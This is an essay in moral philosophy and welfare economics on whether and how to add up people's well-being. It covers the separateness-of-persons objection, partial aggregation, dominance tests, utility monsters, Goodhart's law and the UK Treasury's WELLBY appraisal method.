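A painful hour at the dentist can be worth it for Ann because it spares her a worse toothache later. If her painful hour spares Bob the toothache instead, she gets nothing in return. People who appeal to the separateness of persons think this difference matters morally and that utilitarians ignore it. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He and later critics have accused utilitarians of merging people, permitting losses without compensation, and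 treating people as containers for happiness.

Rawls's own accusation was mainly that utilitarians took the rule a sensible person follows in planning one life and applied it to society, as if everyone were part of a single person. This describes C. I. Lewis's suggestion that we imagine living every life in turn, but not Harsanyi's theorem or Gustafsson's argument, which treat people as separate throughout. A utilitarian who relies on those can agree with Rawls that a society isn't a person.

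Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, considers several meanings of "the separateness of persons" and argues that none gives us a reason to reject adding up well-being across people. He concedes that someone who only claims that one outcome contains more goodness in a sense ignores the separateness of persons, but he thinks this isn't true of someone who asks which outcome each person would prefer if they didn't know who they were.

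Some critics are actually objecting that a total ignores how well-being is distributed. Hirose points out that a rule can combine people's well-being and also give weight to equality, as the egalitarian score does with its penalty for gaps. So this objection applies to the plain sum but not to aggregates like that one.

Robert Nozick objected in 1974 to uncompensated losses. He wrote that using a person for someone else's benefit fails to respect the fact that "his is the only life he has." But Bob has only one life too, and if we always spare Ann, Bob bears an uncompensated loss. A ban on all such losses would also rule out taxing the rich to help the poor. Nozick, who opposed redistributive taxes, could accept this more easily than Rawls, whose theory often requires sacrifices from the well-off.

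Nozick's complaint is more convincing as an argument for limits on how we may treat people, and defenders of the total can accept such limits. We can believe it would be wrong to kill Ann for organs that would save two patients, and still think it would have been better if she had died of natural causes and the patients had recovered.

### A twenty-dollar bill and two tens

The accusation that utilitarians treat people as containers for well-being is about what utilitarians care about. Suppose someone has only enough antidote to save one of two poisoned strangers, who have equally much to live for. She works out that total well-being will be the same whichever one she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a 20-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell, in *Separate people have independent value*, thinks it would be obscene to see human lives as interchangeable in this way.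 Yet her indifference would make sense if she wanted only a high total.

Chappell's solution is to want each person's well-being separately, with one desire for Ann's sake and another for Bob's. Someone with these desires who can save only Ann or Bob will be torn, and will regret the other's death in particular. She can still weigh the two desires against each other, just as a collector might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and mourn the one that burned. On this account, we care about a higher total only because we care about the people who benefit.

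This gives utilitarians a good answer to the argument about what is good for nobody. They can agree that no one benefits from the total itself and that it isn't an extra good alongside the well-being of individual people. If each of five people's survival is worth wanting for that person's own sake, there is more to be glad about when all five survive than when only one does. The number 5 is a count of the survivals worth being glad about.

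Chappell also turns the accusation around. Someone who wants something sweet may lose interest in chocolate after eating fudge, because either would satisfy the same desire. Satisfying one independent desire doesn't remove another, so a person who has several would prefer to satisfy more of them. Chappell compares Amy, who separately wants each person to flourish, with Jim, who wants only that the worst-off person be as well off as possible. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds someone who suffers more, so Amy seems to respect people as separate individuals better than he does.

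The comparison counts against anyone who cares only about the worst-off, but it is less effective against Taurek. He cares about all six people and tosses the coin because he thinks it expresses his concern for each. He could have a separate desire for each person's survival and still refuse to let five desires outweigh one. Chappell would say that preferring more of what you want is part of wanting several things. That is easy to accept when a person wants fudge and a walk for herself, but less obvious when she wants each thing for the sake of a different person. So Chappell explains how it can make sense to prefer saving five, but doesn't prove that Taurek's attitude is confused.

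### What separate concern leaves open

Amy still needs a way to weigh her desires against each other, and different ways lead to different social welfare functions. Two of the earlier policies were A, with (20, 3, 1), and C, with (9, 6, 4). If the strength of each desire is proportional to the person's well-being, Amy prefers A. If she cares more about an extra point of well-being for someone badly off, so that the strength is proportional to the square root of the person's well-being, she prefers C. In both cases she has a separate desire for each person, and her concern for one doesn't depend on how the others are doing.

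Chappell's idea rules out some functions. If concern for one person must stay equally strong whatever happens to others, the ranking must be separable, which excludes the minimum, the median and rank-weighted sums. The average also fails this condition when the population changes, because each point of Ann's well-being adds a third of a point to the average of three people but only a quarter once a fourth person arrives. That leaves a sum of people's well-being or of some function of it, such as the square root. Calling the desires equal doesn't decide between these sums, since the square root also treats everyone by the same rule.

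Bader describes this choice as a choice about how to convert what is good for a person into what is good for the world. A utilitarian who believes in both kinds of good converts at a constant rate. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for the badly off, lets the rate fall as a person becomes better off. Some utilitarians reply that there is no clear difference between how good something is for a person and how much it adds to the goodness of the world. Bader points out that utilitarians who accept both kinds of good can't use this reply, because they need the same distinction even if they convert one to one.

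Chappell's account answers the objection that a total has no value because nobody experiences it. It only partly answers the objection that there is no reason to choose the sum over other ways of combining people's well-being. Anyone who favors the sum must argue separately that a point of well-being counts equally whoever gets it.

### Better for several people together

Bader wants to keep totals and give up good simpliciter. Some utilitarians value people's happiness because it makes the world better. Bader thinks they notice what is good for people but care about something else, like a collector who recognises that a painting is beautiful but values it only for its price.

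If all goodness is goodness for people, we need to explain how one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. Bader explains this by claiming that an outcome can be better for several people taken together. Three people can carry a piano upstairs together, although none of them carries it alone and they don't make up a fourth person who does. He thinks we can compare gains and losses in the same way, from a "plural point of view". If he is right, the argument we started with has a gap, because a higher total could be better for the people taken together even if it isn't good for any one of them or for humanity as a single being.

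Bader also distinguishes being impartial from being impersonal. An impersonal judge tries to evaluate outcomes apart from anyone's point of view. An impartial judge evaluates them from personal points of view but ignores whose they are, so it makes no difference if people swap places or if someone else takes Ann's place at the same level of well-being. Bader can therefore say that the outcome is better if the woman postpones her pregnancy, since the same number of people exist either way.

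Bader does not extend his account to comparisons between populations of different sizes. If a bigger population is better because it includes another happy person, then existing must be better for that person than never existing. Bader thinks this makes no sense, because a comparison needs two lives and there is only one. A life that never happened has no features that could make it better or worse than another. Some philosophers reply that the new life is good for the person who lives it, even if it isn't better than nothing. Bader answers that a good can favour one option only by making it better than the alternative.

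Bader's rule is therefore that one outcome is at least as good as another only if both contain the same number of people and the first has at least as high a total. It ranks (9, 6, 4) above (7, 6, 5), but can't compare either with (9, 6, 4, 5). Nor can it compare (9, 9) with (9, 9, −50), although the second adds a person in torment. Bader accepts that populations of different sizes are incomparable, but this is a serious drawback, because most people think it is worse if such a person exists. The rule's failure to imply this looks like a stronger reason to believe in good simpliciter than to give it up.

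The plural point of view doesn't require us to use the sum either. We might agree that (9, 6, 4) and (7, 6, 5) affect three people together and still disagree about which is better for them. A prioritarian could take the same point of view and give more weight to the third person's gain. Bader gets the sum by assuming, as Chappell did, that people's goods add up at a constant rate.

### Adding only claims that are strong enough

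Other philosophers try to keep part of Taurek's view and part of the utilitarian's. They say people's claims add up only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* describes Alex Voorhoeve's 2014 version as fairly influential.

Suppose a stagehand collapses just before an opera starts, and helping him will delay the performance by a few minutes. Most people think we should help him however large the audience is. This view explains why: a few minutes are so minor compared with his life that we set the viewers' claims aside instead of adding them up. But if we are choosing which of two parks gets a playground, the children at each park have similar claims, so we add them up and build where more children will play.

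The view can produce a cycle. Imagine that a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim on the other side, and compare three groups:

| Group | Loss each person faces | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 100 |
| Ten people | 60 | 600 |
| A hundred people | 35 | 3,500 |

We should help the ten people before the one, and the hundred before the ten, because in each case the smaller claims are strong enough to count against the larger ones. But a loss of 35 is too small to count against a loss of 100, so we should help the one person before the hundred. These choices form a cycle, so they can't be used to rank outcomes from best to worst.

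Parfit also raised a problem about repeated choices. Suppose we think we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, we make this choice once for each person. Everyone gains one year if we always choose the year, but about two years if we always choose a minute for everybody else. A defender could limit the view to choices we make only once, but Parfit thought that a principle with such an exception could be no more than a rule of thumb.

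*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* asks the more basic question of how much the delay at the opera matters in itself. Suppose nobody collapsed, and a careless stage manager kept a googol of viewers (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) waiting for a few minutes. If this matters enormously, our intuitions about tiny harms to vast numbers are badly wrong, and we shouldn't trust the intuition that we must help the stagehand however large the audience. If it matters very little, the viewers' small losses don't add up even when no stronger claim competes with them, which suggests that people's losses never add up. The paper chooses this second option and rejects the middle position.

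A supporter of the middle position could say that how much the delay matters depends on the alternative. The paper calls this baffling, since a leaking sink matters more than a wobbly table whatever it would cost to fix either. A better reply is that the view concerns what people can ask of each other rather than how bad a delay is, and no viewer can reasonably ask a stagehand to risk his life for a few minutes of opera. That would explain why we should help him, but it would leave open whether a googol small delays add up to something worse than his death.

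## The aggregate as a goal for humanity

Someone who wants to improve humanity's well-being doesn't have to choose a social welfare function as long as their decisions help some people and harm nobody, because every function that satisfies the Pareto principle ranks such changes as improvements. The functions give different rankings when one person's gain means another's loss, and the rankings tend to differ more as the trade-off grows.

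Suppose three people each have a well-being of 6, and a policy takes t points from the third person and gives 1.5t points to the first.

| t | Result | Sum | Product | γ = 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (6.75, 6, 5.5) | Better | Better | Better | Worse |
| 1.5 | (8.25, 6, 4.5) | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
| 3 | (10.5, 6, 3) | Better | Worse | Worse | Worse |

When people start out unequal, the sum and the product can rank even a tiny trade-off differently. Starting from (9, 6, 4), the same policy still raises the sum but lowers the product, however small t is. Under the product, a point is worth 2.25 times as much to the third person as to the first, and the first gains only 1.5 points for each point the third loses.

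### Comparing outcomes without choosing a function

We can sometimes rank outcomes that involve trade-offs without settling on a function. Generalised Lorenz dominance is a test for this. List people from the worst off to the best off, add up their well-being one person at a time, and compare the running totals. One profile dominates another if its total is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more. Here are the running totals for the four policies from earlier, A (20, 3, 1), B (5, 5, 5), C (9, 6, 4) and D (8, 8, 1):

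| Policy | Worst off | Worst two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 19 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 17 |

C is ahead of D at every step, so C dominates D. In the other five pairs, each policy is ahead at some step, so the test doesn't rank them. The first column is the minimum and the last is the sum, so the test can't rank two outcomes when the minimum and the sum rank them in opposite orders.

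One profile dominates another exactly when we can turn the second into the first by making people better off, moving well-being from better-off to worse-off people, and letting people swap places. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle and anonymity, and agrees that such transfers never make things worse, is therefore committed to the verdict. That includes utilitarians and egalitarians of most kinds, whatever value of γ they prefer. It excludes anyone who ranks by the median, which puts D above C.

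Magdalou and Moyes, in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, say economists widely agree on using this test as a first step, although it cannot rank every pair of distributions. According to Moore, in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*, it ranked about 82–84% of the pairs of income distributions in two international data sets. A stricter test, which compares the worst off in each distribution, then the second-worst off, and so on, ranked 75–78%. The stricter test ranks none of the pairs among A, B, C and D.

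Those percentages probably overstate how much the test would help a government. When one country is much richer than another, its poor are often better off too, which makes the comparison easy. Policies that compete for the same budget are more likely to resemble A, B and C.

If the test can't rank a pair of profiles, we can add a little information about what people value. Karsu, Morton and Argyris (2017) consider cases in which policymakers have already stated that one profile is better than another. Suppose a government has said that it prefers B to C, and its social welfare function never ranks a mixture of two profiles below both of them. The profile halfway between B and C, (7, 5.5, 4.5), must then be at least as good as C. We couldn't have concluded this from dominance alone, because the halfway profile is better than C for the worst off but has a lower sum.

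### Allowing for uncertain units

Adding up people's well-being requires measuring it in exactly the same unit for everyone. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Amartya Sen (1970) pointed out that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which we can compare people's welfare fully or not at all. He asked what we can conclude if we know only roughly how one person's units compare with another's. In his best-known example, we can be confident that Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome didn't outweigh the losses of all the other Romans, even if we can't say how many units of pleasure Nero got.

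Sen's solution, which he called partial comparability, is to calculate the sum for every reasonable choice of units and accept only the rankings that hold for all of them. Suppose a point on any person's scale might be worth up to r times as much as we thought, or as little as 1/r times as much. Moving from B to C gives the first person 4 points and the second 1 point, and takes 1 point from the third. In the worst case for C, the gains are worth 5/r and the loss is worth r, so C has the higher sum as long as r is below about 2.24. The same method works for the other pairs.

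| Largest error in a unit (r) | Verdicts that hold for all units |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | A is best, then C, D and B |
| 1.5 | A is better than B and D; C is better than B |
| 2 | C is better than B |
| 3 | None |

Dominance settles whether C is better than D, but Sen's method leaves this open when r is 1.5. Dominance allows for disagreement about the function but takes the units as given, while Sen's method uses the sum but allows for doubt about the units. A cautious planner could require a verdict to pass both tests, but none of these six pairs does when r is 1.5, because C and D are the only pair that dominance settles.

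A planner still has to choose between the options in each unsettled pair. Keeping things as they are is also a choice, and people who would have gained from a change can fairly ask why the current policy should get special treatment.

### The utility monster

Robert Nozick imagined a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than anybody else. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) quotes his complaint that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Maximizing average well-being has the same problem when the population is fixed.

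Suppose a monster and nine ordinary people have 100 units of food to share. Each unit gives an ordinary person 1 point of well-being and the monster 10. If we choose the division with the highest score, the result depends on the function:

| Function | Monster's food | Food for each other person | Monster's well-being | Well-being of each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
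| γ = 0.5 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 526 | 5.3 |
| Product (γ = 1) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| γ = 2 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 34 | 10.7 |
| Minimum | 1.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

With a moderate concern for the badly off (γ = 0.5), ordinary people's share shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero as the monster becomes more efficient. A rank-weighted sum has a similar weakness, because a large enough gain to the best-off person can always make up for the small weight on that person. Maximising the product divides the food equally however efficient the monster is, because changing the unit used to measure one person's well-being doesn't change how the product ranks outcomes.

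Barta distinguishes monsters by how their well-being grows as they consume more, and the product does not protect against one whose gains keep accelerating. If the monster's well-being is eˣ, where x is the number of units it eats, maximizing the product gives it 91 units and everyone else 1 each. With γ = 2, the monster gets only about 5 units. When γ is above 1, there is an upper limit on how much one person's well-being can add to the score, so no gain to the monster can make up for large enough losses to everybody else.

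But the functions that resist a greedy monster can give most of the food to a needy one, such as a creature that gets only a thousandth of a point from each unit. Maximising the sum gives this creature nothing. Maximising the minimum gives it 99 of the 100 units and leaves everyone at about 0.1 points. With γ = 2, it gets 78 units. So a planner can't avoid every monster by increasing γ. Barta notes that Nozick had a similar objection to John Rawls's concern for the least advantaged, who might make endless demands on everyone else.

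Barta suggests ruling out monsters with unlimited appetites, because nobody can have a duty to supply infinite goods. That doesn't help with this example, where maximizing the sum only requires giving the monster all 100 units that exist, which we can easily do. Barta's more useful point is that some inequality isn't monstrous, as when a dying patient gets more of a doctor's time than somebody with a minor injury. We object to the monster because the others end up with nothing, and a rule that guarantees each person 5 units would prevent that even if we distributed the rest to maximize the sum.

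Such a being may never exist, but if a planner relies on people's reports, anyone who convinces the planner that they benefit ten times as much as their neighbours will get the food, whether or not the claim is true.

### What happens when a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Life satisfaction scores may be a good guide to how people are doing while nobody has a reason to influence the scores. Once a government rewards officials for raising the average score, they have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise it.

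Suppose a therapy programme costs £1,000 per person and raises reported satisfaction by 0.2 points, while moving the survey to a sunny holiday weekend costs almost nothing and raises it by 0.3 points. An official who cares only about the score will move the survey. Officials could also make it harder for unhappy people to take part, encourage them to move away, or persuade people to expect less from life. They might neglect young children and others whom the survey leaves out. They could do all of this without lying outright about the figures.

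The problem can arise even if everyone is honest. If 20 programmes each raise satisfaction by 0.1 points, and the trial of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest result will on average show a gain of about 0.29 points, nearly three times the true effect. A government that always funds the programme with the best result will keep being disappointed, because choosing the highest estimate also selects for lucky errors.

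Better statistics can reduce these problems. An independent office can fix the date and wording of the survey, and researchers can repeat promising trials before anyone spends much money. A government can also check satisfaction against evidence that is harder to influence, such as sickness or suicide rates. But the more money and careers depend on a number, the more people will look for weaknesses in it. This is a problem with the score rather than with the goal of making people happier, because changing the survey date can raise the score without making anyone happier.

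### Happiness as a goal of government

Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve argue in their textbook that governments should aim for the greatest possible well-being of the people. Much of their case is against gross domestic product (GDP), which became the usual measure of national success after the Second World War even though it counts a dollar the same whoever receives it and leaves out anything people can't buy. They think psychologists can now measure well-being accurately enough for it to replace GDP. They recommend looking for new policies first in the areas of life that cause the most misery.

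Critics say that people get used to hardship, so a government that relies on reported feelings will do too little about it. Layard and De Neve reply that the rich get used to their money as well, so taking some of it for the poor reduces the well-being of the rich less than we might expect. That is a good reply about income, but it doesn't help a woman who has grown used to a controlling husband and reports the same satisfaction as her freer neighbour. Critics also worry that a government concerned with feelings will interfere in people's lives. Layard and De Neve reply that freedom is very important to well-being. But that makes the case for freedom depend on what surveys find, and many critics think people should be free even if it doesn't make them happier.

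British officials already have a method for applying this idea. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses a unit called the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. It values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a policy raises participants' satisfaction in a trial by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person per year.

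The price comes from two kinds of evidence. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end of the range matches, as closely as possible, the value the government already gives to a year of life in good health. The upper end comes from research on what people would pay for higher satisfaction. Because the price is the same for everybody, richer people's well-being doesn't count for more. The guidance also values a gain from 3 to 4 as much as one from 7 to 8, so the method simply adds up satisfaction and converts the total into money.

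The 0 to 10 scale also prevents a utility monster from appearing in the figures, because nobody can gain more than ten points a year, which is worth £130,000. But this only limits what officials record, so if someone already at 10 becomes much happier, they record no benefit.

The method can give quite different results from asking people what they would pay. In a study for Anglian Water that the Treasury uses as an example, the WELLBY value of sewage flooding a home was £145,220 per property, while a survey about reducing the risk of such a flood implied £101,500. For sewage outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. According to the guidance, the WELLBY values are based on floods that customers experienced, whereas the survey was about a hypothetical risk, and other factors may have affected the satisfaction of flooded households.

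Officials use WELLBYs. For example, the Scottish Government refers to the method in an evaluation of its work on child poverty, as a way to value the rise in life satisfaction when someone moves from unemployment into a job, beyond the effect of higher income. But maximising WELLBYs has not become government's overall goal. In the 2026 *Green Book*, HM Treasury still refers officials to separate guidance for the value of a WELLBY. It tells them that no single summary figure is enough to judge whether a proposal is good value, and that they must also consider risks, how benefits are distributed and effects they can't put a price on.

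Political support for going further has been limited. Nancy Hey of the What Works Centre for Wellbeing welcomed the guidance in her *Summary of HM Treasury's Green Book* (2021), but the centre closed in April 2024. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She said the new *Green Book* reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing and offered a meeting with a minister, but didn't commit to an update (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Her government ended the same year, according to the label on a progress report about HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025*. HM Treasury revised the *Green Book* again on 28 October 2026 and listed only a change to discounting.

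Campaigners want much more. In October 2026, the World Wellbeing Movement, a charity, complained in *Wellbeing and the Budget* that departments use the guidance "in a limited and inconsistent way" and said the overall goal should be "a measurably happier UK". In December, its *Wellbeing and the 10 Year Plan* called for a "Minister for Happiness", an annual statement to Parliament and a national framework to raise measured well-being. Many researchers sympathise. In a survey by the World Wellbeing Panel, the largest group of respondents who discussed how to use the evidence wanted well-being measures in the formal rules for appraising policies.

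The campaigners' proposals would increase the risk from Goodhart's law. An analyst using past data to compare two flood defences has little opportunity to influence how satisfied people say they are, but a minister whose reputation depends on next year's average satisfaction score has both the opportunity and a motive to influence it.

Other critics doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to add up. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that equating well-being with life satisfaction is an implausible version of the view that well-being consists in getting what we want. If Plant is right, even a perfectly measured total of life satisfaction would not be a total of well-being. A rise in satisfaction would not be good by definition, though officials could reasonably keep using the surveys as evidence, since dissatisfied people often have something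 wrong in their lives.

### Judging by the total without aiming at it

We can use the total to judge outcomes without having it in mind when we act. Sidgwick thought general happiness was the ultimate standard of right conduct, but denied that a wish to promote it was always the best motive. A nurse trying to comfort the patient in front of her probably does more for total well-being than one who keeps asking how to raise it.

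Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and saves 500 lives. Its surgeons decide to maximise the number of survivors, so five times a year they kill a patient and use the organs to save two others. This seems to save five more lives a year. But rumours spread and 2% of patients stay away, including ten whom the hospital would have saved. By trying to maximise survivors, the surgeons end up with five fewer a year than if they had never considered killing patients.

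Layard and De Neve make a similar argument about rights. They think society needs firm moral rules and legal rights because these make people's lives go better, and that we should choose the rules by their effect on well-being. The argument's weak point is that it depends on consequences. If the surgeons could be certain that nobody would find out, the killings would raise the total. Utilitarians can reply that real surgeons are never entitled to such certainty. But someone who thinks the killings would be wrong even in secret can use the total only to rank outcomes, not as the standard of right action.

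The distinction also helps when we ask who could have the happiness of humanity as a goal. No institution is responsible for all of it. The *Green Book*, for example, defines the social value of a proposal as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. Suppose a country recruits foreign nurses, and its own residents gain 3 million points of well-being while people in the nurses' home countries lose 5 million. Recruiting them serves the government's aim but makes the world worse, judged by total well-being. We can use that standard even if we don't want a world government that tries to maximise the total.

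### Goals for each person

Instead of aiming for a high total, we could state the goal in terms of what each person should have. We could guarantee everyone a minimum level of well-being, look for changes that benefit everyone, protect people's rights, or agree on a fair way to decide. If the three people start at (6, 5, 3), these goals have different implications for policies A to D:

| Goal | Policies it supports | What remains open |
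|---|---|---|
| Everyone has at least 4 | B and C | Which of the two is better |
| Everyone gains | C | What to do if no policy benefits everyone |
| Nobody violates anyone's rights | Depends on how each policy works | Which permissible policy is best |
| A majority prefers it to each alternative | C, if people vote for their own well-being | Whether the minority gets enough |

A floor prevents the worst results of maximising a total. It blocks A and D, and it would have protected the ordinary people from the greedy monster. The groups of students who chose a guaranteed minimum in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments combined a floor with an average. But a floor doesn't remove the need to aggregate when we can't bring everyone up to it. Suppose the floor is 4 and we can either raise one person from 3.9 to 4 or another from 1 to 3. We should help the first if we count the people below the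 floor, but the second if we add up how far people fall short. A government that aims to reduce "happiness poverty", as the World Wellbeing Movement wants, has to choose between these methods, and a simple count gives officials a reason to neglect the most miserable people.

Requiring gains for everyone avoids comparisons between people, but it makes the starting point very important and protects existing advantages, including unfair ones. C benefits all three people if they start at (6, 5, 3). If they start at (18, 2, 1), the first person would lose 9 points under C and could veto it, although the other two would gain 4 and 3 points.

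Rights limit how we may pursue any goal, and Nozick thought these limits would keep us from sacrificing people to the monster. If the nine ordinary people grew the food, a right to keep it means nobody may take it from them. But if all ten find the food on an uninhabited island, we still have to decide how to share it. Rights can also conflict with a floor on well-being, since bringing everyone up to 4 may require taxing someone who objects.

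A fair procedure may help when none of these goals is enough to decide between policies. If people voted on the four policies two at a time, C would beat each of the others, because the second and third people would prefer it to A, the first two would prefer it to B, and the first and third would prefer it to D. But the first two people would also vote for (10, 7, 0) over C, leaving the third with nothing. That is a good reason to agree on a minimum for each person, or a set of rights, before anyone votes.

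People could vote on the function itself instead, before they know which policies it will favour. That makes it harder for them to pick whichever function benefits them most. If the losers ask why the government used this function and not another, it can answer that they had an equal say in choosing it. Future generations and animals can't vote, though, so someone would still have to decide how much their well-being counts.
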